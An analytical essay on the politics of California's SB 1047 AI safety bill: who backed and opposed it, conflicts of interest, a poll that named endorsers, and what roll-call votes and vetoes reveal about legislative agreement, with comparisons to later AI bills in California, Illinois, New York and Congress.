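Few of the legislators who voted on SB 1047 could judge how well a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, but all of them could see who supported the bill. Prominent supporters can help a bill in several ways. Experts can help write it. Voters who know nothing else about the bill can use the position of a familiar person or group to guess which side they would take if they studied it. Politicians can point to a respected endorser if people complain about their vote. When a company endorses rules it would have to follow, lawmakers learn that at least one such company expects to cope with them.

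Expert drafting and endorsements can backfire. Experts who draft a bill can look like lobbyists, and famous experts who oppose it can offset their influence. Voters may turn against a bill because they dislike someone who supports it, and a respected opponent makes it easier for politicians to justify voting no. A company's endorsement may make people suspect that the company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

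### Who supported SB 1047

Scott Wiener represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill and relied partly on anonymous supporters for its account, traces his interest to conversations with people worried about AI, some at "A.I. salons" in the city. In 2023 he announced that he wanted to write a bill and asked the organisations that later sponsored it for help. Pirate Wires (2024), a news site critical of the bill, claimed that one of these organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had written the bill "in all but name". It also quoted the fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, as saying that the fund gave technical advice but Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

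The three sponsoring organisations had different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Fortune reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded that nonprofit. This connection helps explain why critics attacked effective altruism along with the bill. Encode Justice organised young people. Economic Security California Action was part of a progressive network that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely. Astral Codex Ten credits that network with the idea for CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. CalCompute probably won over some people who would have ignored a bill only about catastrophes.

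Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the bill scientific authority. In their letter of 7 August, Bengio and colleagues argued that the bill was mild, since companies would assess their own models and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. They thought a federal law would be better but did not expect a gridlocked Congress to pass one. They also predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake within a year, once companies released more capable models. If the attacks by AI agents in July 2026 confirmed this, they did so about a year later than predicted.

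The sponsoring organisations counted more than 120 employees of leading AI companies among SB 1047's supporters. On 23 August, two days after OpenAI came out against the bill, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) told Newsom that its signers had joined the company to make its systems safe, and that the race to build more general AI could lead to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such support is persuasive because these people know the work and have little to gain from contradicting an employer.

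Unions and artists backed SB 1047 for other reasons. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, supported the bill in its last weeks. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had been fighting AI copies of its members' voices and faces, which the bill did not regulate. Dean Ball, the critic who helped write AIPI's September poll, thought many of the actors simply disliked AI. He warned that the AI safety movement could become the "anti-AI" movement its opponents said it was. The broad coalition may have made the bill somewhat less credible to people who worked in technology, but it also showed legislators that the supporters were not all from one small movement.

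Elon Musk called his endorsement "a tough call". The bill would have applied to his company xAI if it trained a large enough model, and he was hard to portray as hostile to technology. But he was an awkward ally for Wiener, a Democrat, who told KQED that neither man was a fan of the other (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*). Musk's support was also less independent than it looked, because Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI.

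### Who opposed it

OpenAI (2024) objected to regulation by the state rather than to the bill's aim. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on 21 August that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that separate state laws would slow innovation. He thought states should stick to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that the federal government should handle such things.

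Google and Meta also sent objections to Wiener. ThePrint reported that Meta wrote that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its models.

Other opponents rejected the basic design. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that regulating the technology rather than its harmful uses was a "fundamental mistake". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), whose signers came from across the political spectrum, made the same objection. Li complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and that its threshold would cover university research if public funding grew large enough. Andreessen Horowitz made the constitutional argument that the bill would burden trade between states far more than it would benefit California.

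Opponents in Congress included Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, whose districts covered much of Silicon Valley. They had to consider local employers, but they also knew more about technology than most politicians. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, also opposed the bill, so a Democrat who wanted to vote no could point to her without seeming hostile to him.

Some of these opponents relied on one another. Kwon cited Lofgren and Pelosi in OpenAI's letter, and Pelosi had cited Li. A governor who counted the opponents would have overestimated how many had reached their view of the bill independently.

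### How Anthropic came to give qualified support

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and might or might not if they made only some. Hank Dempsey, who handled state policy for the company, wanted the state to require a published safety protocol without dictating its contents. The developer would share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

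Dempsey defended this liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts would not blame a manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because it could not realistically have stopped the attack. But AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, so he thought they had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. He opposed fining developers before any harm occurred because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's safety policy had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

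| What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs, except over missing or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | No fines without harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
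| No Frontier Model Division | Division removed, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| No criminal penalty for perjury | Adopted |
| Fine-tuned models covered above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum, plus a computation threshold |
| No duty for cloud-computing companies to identify large customers | Duty kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
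| Narrower whistleblower protections | Anthropic's objection not met |

The last row shows that the bill's supporters disagreed about what it should contain. Bengio and colleagues had specifically praised the whistleblower protections.

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original". He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said the company was not certain. He expected that companies like Anthropic could comply, and he liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, since some competitors had vague ones or none. A company that already has such a protocol loses little from a law requiring one and may gain if its competitors must catch up.

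Amodei still worried that the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its "reasonable care" standard, which could bring back the enforcement before harm that Anthropic had wanted removed. He never asked Newsom to sign. Brice reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill, while Astral Codex Ten counted the company as a supporter. The letter fits Brice's description better. Newsom could cite it to justify signing the bill, or quote its doubts just as easily to justify a veto.

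Wiener said that the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also told KQED that he made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state had a huge budget deficit. Removing a new regulator would have saved money regardless of Anthropic's views, so the table probably overstates the company's influence.

Dempsey had predicted that reducing the bill to its "safety core" could broaden support. The bill was partly reduced in this way, but the change won over almost nobody else of note. NetChoice's signers accepted that the amendments were in good faith but still wanted a veto. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats but continued to object. This was to be expected given their objections, because no amendment could turn a California bill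 into a federal law, and regulating only misuse would have required a different bill. Amodei's explanation was that the supporters had taken too long to remove needless burdens.

### Alleged conflicts of interest

The best-known allegation against a supporter concerned Hendrycks. Gray Swan, a company he co-founded, launched publicly in July 2024 with tools for testing and securing AI models. Pirate Wires pointed out that SB 1047 would require audits and suggested that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create.

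Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether a developer had done what it promised, much as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that such audits would still need test results, which a developer might buy from Gray Swan. On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) denied that it was or would become a compliance auditor and said it had no position on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He stayed on as an unpaid adviser (Gray Swan, 2024; Fortune, 2024).

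The allegation had some substance, since a law that requires more testing is good for companies that sell tests. But the bill would have covered only a few developers, and he gave up his direct financial interest by divesting a month before the final votes, though people could still suspect that it had affected his earlier advice. The Center for AI Safety, however, had been warning about catastrophic risk before Gray Swan launched, so he did not need a financial motive to want the bill.

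On the other side, critics focused on Li's startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Her article against the bill should have mentioned the company, because readers took her to be writing as an academic. The bill's rules for developers would have applied to World Labs only if it had spent more than $100 million on computation to train a single model, or more than $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning of a covered model. It could have afforded either, although training such an expensive model would have used up much of its money. Andreessen Horowitz itself had a larger financial interest, because it had invested in many AI developers.

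Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, later questioned his own role. According to Fortune (2024), he told a conference in December 2024 that investors should have a voice, but that in this case "I was actually driving the conversation". He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. He still opposed SB 1047, which he called the worst of the many AI bills that American lawmakers had considered.

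Pelosi faced an allegation that her opposition was politically motivated. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, and Fortune noted Politico's suggestion that he might one day run against her daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections". Wiener won the seat in 2026, but that is little evidence of her motives two years earlier. She also represented a city with many AI companies, which would explain her position without any family interest.

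### What happened when a poll named names

One question in AIPI's September 2024 poll with Ball listed the bill's supporters as most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the Service Employees International Union's California branch. It listed the opponents as Pelosi, Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and AI startups and investors. Respondents sided with the supporters by 48% to 33%. The same respondents had favoured the supporters' side by 54% to 28% when they considered arguments without the names.

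| Respondents | Arguments alone | Names with new arguments | Change in the supporters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% to 28% | 48% to 33% | From 26 points to 15 |
| Democrats | 61% to 24% | 50% to 32% | From 37 points to 18 |
| Republicans | 46% to 35% | 47% to 38% | From 11 points to 9 |

Almost all of the movement in these two parties was among Democrats. This may be because they trusted Pelosi and Breed, two prominent members of their own party, and distrusted Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that July. The share of all respondents who took neither side rose only from 18% to 19%, so the net shift was from support to opposition rather than to uncertainty.

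But AIPI also changed the arguments when it added names. In the earlier question, opponents warned about concentrated power, said that laws should deal with current harms, and wanted long-term risks left to the federal government. In the later one, they warned about burdensome rules, vague language and damage to startups. The supporters' case changed too, and now included a claim that the bill would keep California at the forefront of innovation. Democrats may have reacted to the point about startups rather than to Pelosi.

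A clean test would randomly split the sample in half and show both halves the same arguments, but include the names for only one. To find out whether Musk helped or hurt, pollsters would need further groups that saw only his name. They should also try naming the large companies that opposed the bill, since AIPI's summary listed startups and investors as opponents but left out OpenAI, Google and Meta. Respondents who distrusted big AI companies might have backed the bill more strongly if they had known those companies opposed it.

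Research on other policy questions suggests that a bill's endorsers and opponents can influence voters. *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters who had just voted on five competing insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed people. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) found in an experiment on housing and immigration policy that a leader of the other party could drive people away from a proposal, while their own party's leader did little to attract them. That fits the idea that Musk's support hurt SB 1047 with Democrats, but it makes it look less likely that Pelosi's opposition swayed them. Neither study dealt with AI, and party loyalties may matter less on a subject where the parties have no settled positions.

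### The companies' stance on later bills

SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature with OpenAI, Google and Meta against it, so a bill can pass there without the support of the largest AI companies. It is harder to tell from the later bills whether such support helps win a governor's signature, because companies tended to endorse bills that required less of them.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (by then renamed Encode AI), also sponsored SB 53 in 2025. The Secure AI Project joined them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. Wiener's office could now also cite Li, whom Newsom had appointed after the veto to help lead a working group on AI. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as carrying out the group's recommendations. The group had not endorsed any bill, but its report made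 it hard to dismiss SB 53 as the work of people who knew nothing about the industry.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. The bill generally gave companies 15 days to report serious incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for the year before. But it created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, so it was weaker than the bill Anthropic had recommended in 2024. Amodei had argued then that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

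Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence that an endorsement can help. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it while the legislature was considering it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the company still preferred federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in developing "aligned frameworks", WTOP reported. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted states not to regulate frontier models. When the trade group TechNet objected in May to the bill's yearly outside audits, legislators already knew that two of the companies that would be audited supported the bill. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

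Parts of SB 315 were also stricter than what the companies had accepted before, so they did not simply wait for the weakest possible bill. The bill requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although Anthropic had argued in 2024 that 72 hours was too short.

SB 315 was still much less demanding than SB 1047. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape SB 315, explained that the auditors it requires check whether a company follows its own safety framework, even if the framework is poor. That is close to what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. California and New York had already passed similar laws, so most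 of Illinois's requirements would have added little work. The near-unanimous vote also suggests that the bill would probably have passed anyway.

OpenAI endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day Governor Newsom signed them, so its endorsement cannot have helped them through the legislature. It could have influenced Newsom's decision to sign only if OpenAI had told him of its support beforehand.

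The evidence therefore suggests that companies mostly endorsed bills that were weaker or likely to pass anyway. They may have had more influence during negotiations, by making clear which provisions they would fight. An early endorsement of a demanding bill whose fate was uncertain would be stronger evidence of influence. Anthropic's letter of August 2024 comes closest, but it coincided with OpenAI's opposition, did not ask the governor to sign the bill, and did not prevent the veto.

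## What votes in a legislature say about agreement

On 21 May 2024, the California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The result is weak evidence that nearly all senators agreed on how to regulate frontier models, because California's legislators vote for almost everything that reaches them and often stay silent when they object.

The table combines the tallies in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and FastDemocracy's bill history. "No vote recorded" is California's entry for a member who abstained, was absent or did not press a button.

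| Stage | Date in 2024 | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 2 April | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 23 April | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | 16 May | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate floor | 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 18 June | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 2 July | 9 | 1 | 2 |
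| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 15 August | 11 | 3 | Not listed |
| Assembly floor | 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The early committee votes were unanimous only among the members who voted. On the Assembly's privacy committee, the members who did not vote were the three Republicans, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Open States also lists both Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee as not voting.

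Opposition in the Senate also grew less over the summer than the number of noes did. The noes rose from one to nine, but the ayes fell only from 32 to 30, while the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. Most of the new noes therefore probably came from senators who had already withheld their support in May.

The Assembly was more divided. It had 79 members at the time, 62 of them Democrats. FastDemocracy lists 48 ayes by name, 46 from Democrats and two from Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. So 16 Democrats, about a quarter of them, did not vote for a Democratic senator's bill. One of the 16, Jacqui Irwin, had voted for it in the privacy committee in June. A member may vote for a bill in committee only to keep it moving and perhaps see it improved.

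Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly result that day as 41 to 9. A bill needs 41 ayes to pass, so this may have been the tally when SB 1047 reached that number. If so, the seven ayes and seven noes added later came from members who knew their votes would not change the result. Members can also change their votes afterwards if nobody objects. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for the same day records three members changing from "aye" to "not voting" on another bill. The official roll call therefore partly reflects how members want others to see them.

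### The habit of voting yes

Whether 48 to 16 is a close vote by California's standards depends on how its legislators usually vote. CalMatters analysed more than a million votes that sitting members had cast in committees and on the floor since 2017. Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time and had no vote recorded 4.5% of the time. Republicans voted "no" about 21% of the time and had no vote recorded about 12% of the time. One Democrat, Mike Fong, had cast more than 6,000 votes and had never voted "no".

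At those rates, about three of the Assembly's 62 Democrats would have failed to vote for SB 1047, but the actual number was 16. About 11 of the 17 Republicans would have voted for it, but only two did. The bill was therefore very contentious by the Assembly's standards.

The votes on other bills that day support this. In one run of 20 bills in the Assembly Journal, 16 drew no opposing votes, and the one with the least support got 57 ayes. That bill had 16 noes, the same as SB 1047, but six members did not vote on it, compared with 15 on SB 1047. The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly had already passed all 20 bills once and was only approving the Senate's changes.

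Some members abstain rather than vote no because they do not want to offend the bill's author, and others because they worry that an opponent or campaign group will use the vote against them. Bill Essayli, then a Republican Assembly member, called not voting "a polite 'no'". Mike Gatto, a former Democratic member, told CalMatters that some abstain because they want the author to offer them something.

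Legislators can also kill a bill that most of their chamber supports by not voting on it. In 2023, 22 California senators from both parties signed on to a bill requiring judges to warn convicted fentanyl dealers that they could face murder charges if they sold the drug again and someone died. The bill needed 21 votes to pass the Senate, but it first had to get through the Public Safety Committee, where the four Democrats, including Scott Wiener, did not vote. It died without a recorded no vote, as CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* reported.

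Public pressure can undo this, though few bills get enough attention for that to happen. That year, Democrats on the Assembly's Public Safety Committee blocked a bill on child sex trafficking in the same way. After widespread condemnation, Newsom intervened, some of the Democrats apologised, and the committee passed the bill on a second vote.

### How bills die

Most California bills that fail never reach a vote at which they could pass. CalMatters sorted the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session by how they died.

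| What happened to the bill | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on an appropriations committee's suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
| Never got a committee hearing | 668 | 28% |
| Withdrawn by its author | 364 | 15% |
| Had a hearing but went no further | 274 | 11% |
| Failed because too many members did not vote | 27 | 1% |
| Voted down | 25 | 1% |

Republicans wrote 23 of the 25 bills that members voted down. According to Gatto, some Assembly speakers have also required authors to prove they had enough votes before bringing a bill to the floor. Floor votes therefore look lopsided partly because bills without enough support rarely reach the floor.

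This makes SB 1047's survival on the suspense file in both houses better evidence of support than any of its committee tallies. The leaders of either house could easily have stopped it there without making anyone vote against it, and they chose not to. They may have supported the bill, owed Wiener a favour, or expected the governor to veto it.

CalMatters also reported that Newsom vetoed 189 of the 2,252 bills that reached him in the session, more than seven times the number that legislators voted down. This understates his vetoes, because the 189 vetoes are from 2024 alone, while the 2,252 bills are from both years of the session. A table in California Globe lists 156 vetoes among 1,046 bills in 2023 and 189 among 1,206 in 2024. An earlier CalMatters article also gave 156 vetoes for 2023. The two yearly bill totals add up to 2,252, which matches the session count in *2023-24 California Legislative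 Session* (Micheli, 2024). Newsom therefore vetoed 345 bills over the session, or 15% of those that reached him and nearly 14 times the number that legislators voted down.

### How much one aye is worth

A simple calculation shows why an aye vote is weak evidence of agreement in a legislature like this. Its figures are all assumed, because nobody has measured legislators' private views of AI safety bills.

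Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular member privately favours a bill. Suppose also that members who favour it vote aye 99% of the time, and members with private doubts vote aye 90% of the time, out of party loyalty or courtesy. If the member votes aye, the chance that he or she favours the bill becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.99 / 1.89 ≈ 52%.

The observer has learned almost nothing, because doubters would probably have voted aye too.

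Now suppose the bill is contentious enough that doubters vote aye only 60% of the time, while supporters do so 95% of the time because some of them also feel the pressure. An aye then raises the chance that the legislator supports the bill to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, which is still far from proof. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' chances of voting aye, which is 1.1 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second.

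A missing aye is much stronger evidence of a member's view than an aye. Under the first set of assumptions, a member who does not vote aye has only about a 9% chance of favouring the bill (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10)). Absences weaken this evidence because supporters miss votes too. If supporters and opponents are both absent for 4% of votes, the chance rises to about 27%.

Neither set of assumptions fits the Assembly's vote on SB 1047. If half of its 79 members had favoured the bill, there would have been about 75 ayes under the first set and about 61 under the second. The bill received 48. Either doubters felt freer to withhold their votes than in the example, or well under half of the members favoured the bill. The roll call is not enough to tell which, but the usual pressure to vote aye did not get every member to do so.

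### Votes that are better evidence

A vote is better evidence of what a member thinks when someone who disagreed would have been unlikely to cast it. Votes across party lines are often of this kind. CalMatters reported in July 2026 that California's legislators had voted against the majority of their party less than 1% of the time since 2023. The ayes of Republicans Mathis and Waldron on SB 1047 are therefore better evidence of agreement than any two Democratic ayes.

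Legislators who cross party lines may be following their voters rather than their own judgment. Greg Wallis, the Republican who broke with his party most often, won his first election by 85 votes. His votes with Democrats are fairly good evidence that he thought his district would accept the bills, but weaker evidence that he liked them.

A vote that hurts the member politically is also harder to explain as habit. In 2023, Jasmeet Bains was the only Democrat to vote against Newsom's bill to penalise oil companies for high profits, and the speaker temporarily removed her from a committee. Three years later, an opponent used her moderate votes against her when she ran for Congress, and she lost the primary. Those votes probably reflected her views. A vote for an AI safety bill would provide similar evidence if, for example, a super PAC had already threatened to spend millions against the bill's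 supporters.

Votes on hostile amendments also test how firmly members support a bill. Opponents can propose a change that removes the bill's main duty, or one that appeals to some of its supporters and repels others. A member with mild doubts can vote for the change and still claim to support the bill. A majority that keeps rejecting such changes has repeatedly chosen the bill over specific alternatives, which takes firmer support than approving it once.

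SB 1047 changed a great deal, but FastDemocracy's history lists no floor vote in either chamber that made members choose between a stronger and a weaker version. Wiener accepted the most important cuts in August, before the Assembly voted, so an aye for the final text does not show whether a member would have voted for the July version.

### Who agreed with whom, and on what

After the Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a California State Senate press release that the "vast majority of Californians support this bill" and that it was great to see lawmakers agree. He was combining two kinds of evidence. Voters who backed SB 1047 in polls had mostly read only a description of it, while legislators voted on a specific text under pressure from colleagues and lobbyists. The 48 ayes were 61% of the Assembly, almost the same as the bill's support in the fairest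 poll, but that is a coincidence.

Agreement on a goal is also much easier to reach than agreement on the text of a bill. Voters, experts, companies and the governor disagreed about SB 1047 mainly over who should regulate AI and how. Nearly all of them would have agreed that AI developers should try to prevent catastrophes, but that agreement would not have helped anyone write the bill.

Legislators vote on the text of a bill, so roll calls contain little direct evidence about their goals. A legislator may vote against a bill because they reject its aim, think it is too weak, or would prefer Congress to act. Those who vote for it may support only part of it. Interviews and surveys of legislators are better for finding out the reasons for their votes.

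### Why early state AI bills had support from both parties

Jacobson and colleagues used such a survey and the debates on four early state AI laws to identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its advocates define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill seems to belong to.

The legislators who answered the survey broadly agreed on general aims but differed over methods. Of these legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% supported managing AI carefully. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred something less formal. They were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more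 staff and expertise on AI.

Idaho shows how legislators could turn the first kind of agreement into a unanimous vote. In 2019, Republican legislator Greg Chaney proposed rules for the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. His bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Other members disputed that there was any racial bias to fix, so Chaney dropped that requirement but kept a duty to let the public inspect the software's data and documents. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill without opposition.

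The vote was unanimous, but groups had quite different reasons to support the bill. Civil liberties advocates worried about unaccountable software. The bail insurance industry, whose trade association helped draft the bill, stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail.

Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 it required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill passed its House committee without debate or witnesses and had support from both parties. Two years later, a Democratic proposal required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it contained no penalties.

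In Colorado, votes seem to have depended on who took part in the debate as well as on the subject. A 2021 bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill was stricter in some ways, but Republicans split on it. The two bills differed in so many ways that it is impossible to tell how much the academics contributed to the split.

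Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a light duty to inform people because it cost businesses little and might forestall stricter rules, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards those rules. The agreement broke down when someone proposed the next step. By then, legislators had also begun to connect AI with subjects on which the parties already disagreed, such as racial justice.

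The study covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often partisanship stopped a bill from passing. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, no legislative office in California answered it, and none of the four laws dealt with frontier models. Still, the explanation fits SB 1047 reasonably well. Preventing a biological attack is not a partisan goal, but the bill's tools included fines, lawsuits by the attorney general and a new oversight board. Most Republicans in the survey did not favour this kind of formal regulation.

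Bills could still win broad support since then despite partisanship. The Illinois House voted unanimously for SB 315, though that bill added fairly little to what other states already required. A bill that required developers to delay a profitable model would test whether legislators also agree on stricter requirements.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

The most lopsided vote on AI regulation in Congress, the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, is easy to misread. The House had narrowly passed a budget bill containing the moratorium in May 2025, but members voted on the whole budget, so their votes don't show what they thought of the moratorium. The Senate voted on it separately on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

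The bargaining in the days before the vote explains much of the result. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to keep the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws such as her state's rules against copying musicians' voices. The two agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. Critics argued that the exceptions would not work. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after making it and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The moratorium's supporters had clearly lost by the time of the vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

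The 99 senators therefore included both opponents of preemption and some who had been trying to pass it only days before. A Senate divided 55 to 45 on preemption could have produced the same final tally. The collapse of the compromise is better evidence of the Senate's views, because it suggests that Cruz could not assemble a majority even for a shorter moratorium with exceptions.

Voters were much less united than senators. In a national poll of 1,022 voters that Common Sense Media ran with the polling firm Echelon Insights in May 2025, 59% opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it, whereas 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted to remove it. If anything, the poll probably overstates the opposition, because Common Sense Media was leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the moratorium, and one poll question was whether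 voters agreed that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

In the poll, 52% of voters said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill as a whole, and only 15% said it made them more likely. Republican leaders very much wanted the budget to pass, so dropping an unpopular clause was an easy choice for them, whatever they thought about state AI laws.

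Supporters of preemption kept putting money and effort into it after the 99 to 1 vote, which suggests that the vote overstated the level of agreement. Later in 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026, Leading the Future's election campaign and Jay Obernolte's efforts in the House targeted state laws again.

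### New York's warning labels

The reverse happened in New York in 2026, when the legislature almost unanimously passed a bill and the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required generative AI platforms to display a notice that their output might be inaccurate. It was not an AI safety bill in the same sense as SB 1047, because it did not address large-scale harm. Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it after Meta's AI platform invented sexual harassment allegations in 2024 against several state lawmakers, including the two of them.

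That history may partly explain the lopsided vote, since legislators had an unusually personal reason to dislike AI errors. The duty also looked small, because some platforms, including ChatGPT, already displayed such a warning.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* reported that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objected to requiring the same notice on every system regardless of context. She thought the bill might violate the constitutional protection of free speech because it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had also raised constitutional objections, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her.

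A company could agree that users should see a warning, and even provide one, but still oppose a law requiring it. Vanel believed he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry. The near-unanimous vote did not reveal the remaining dispute, which became apparent only when the bill reached the one official who could block it alone.

Hochul and Vanel may not disagree much. Vanel said after the veto that he hoped they both thought some disclosure was important, and that if they disagreed only "on the how", he could talk to her about it. A bill limited to systems that people use for factual information might satisfy them both. If Hochul vetoed that bill too, it would be much better evidence than the first veto that she opposed mandatory warnings altogether.

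### Vetoes of popular bills

A veto, like a lopsided vote, is a poor measure of how much politicians agree. Most of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had enough votes for an override. CalMatters described one of them, a bill by Wiener to license the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, which had passed 70 to 0 and 38 to 2. If vetoes reflected how divided the state's politicians were, Newsom should have been much more likely to sign that bill than SB 1047.

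Newsom's vetoes also don't mainly reflect disputes between the parties. Capitol Weekly counted 123 vetoes in 2025, and its figures imply that his fellow Democrats wrote about 93% of those bills. Chris Micheli, the lobbyist who compiled the session totals, found that budget concerns accounted for 30% of the 2024 vetoes and disagreements over policy for only 27%. In another 22%, Newsom considered the bill unnecessary or thought it interfered with the work of other agencies or local governments.

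Lawmakers sometimes accept such reasons for vetoing their bills. The governor vetoed a bill on homelessness and youth unemployment by Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member, after the Senate had passed it unanimously. Alanis told CalMatters that he understood the governor's concern about its cost, and he planned to try again the next year.

The possibility of a veto also affects how legislators vote. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that members are happy to let the governor "be the naysayer" and kill a bill for them. A member who privately doubted SB 1047 could vote aye to please its supporters, expecting Newsom to veto it. If some of the 48 Assembly members who voted aye did this, the legislature and the governor disagreed about the bill less than their official actions suggest.

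## Why a governor vetoes a bill that polls well

Legislators can leave the decision on an awkward bill to the governor, who can't pass it on to anyone else. If companies leave the state after he signs a bill, or a disaster follows his veto, people will blame him.

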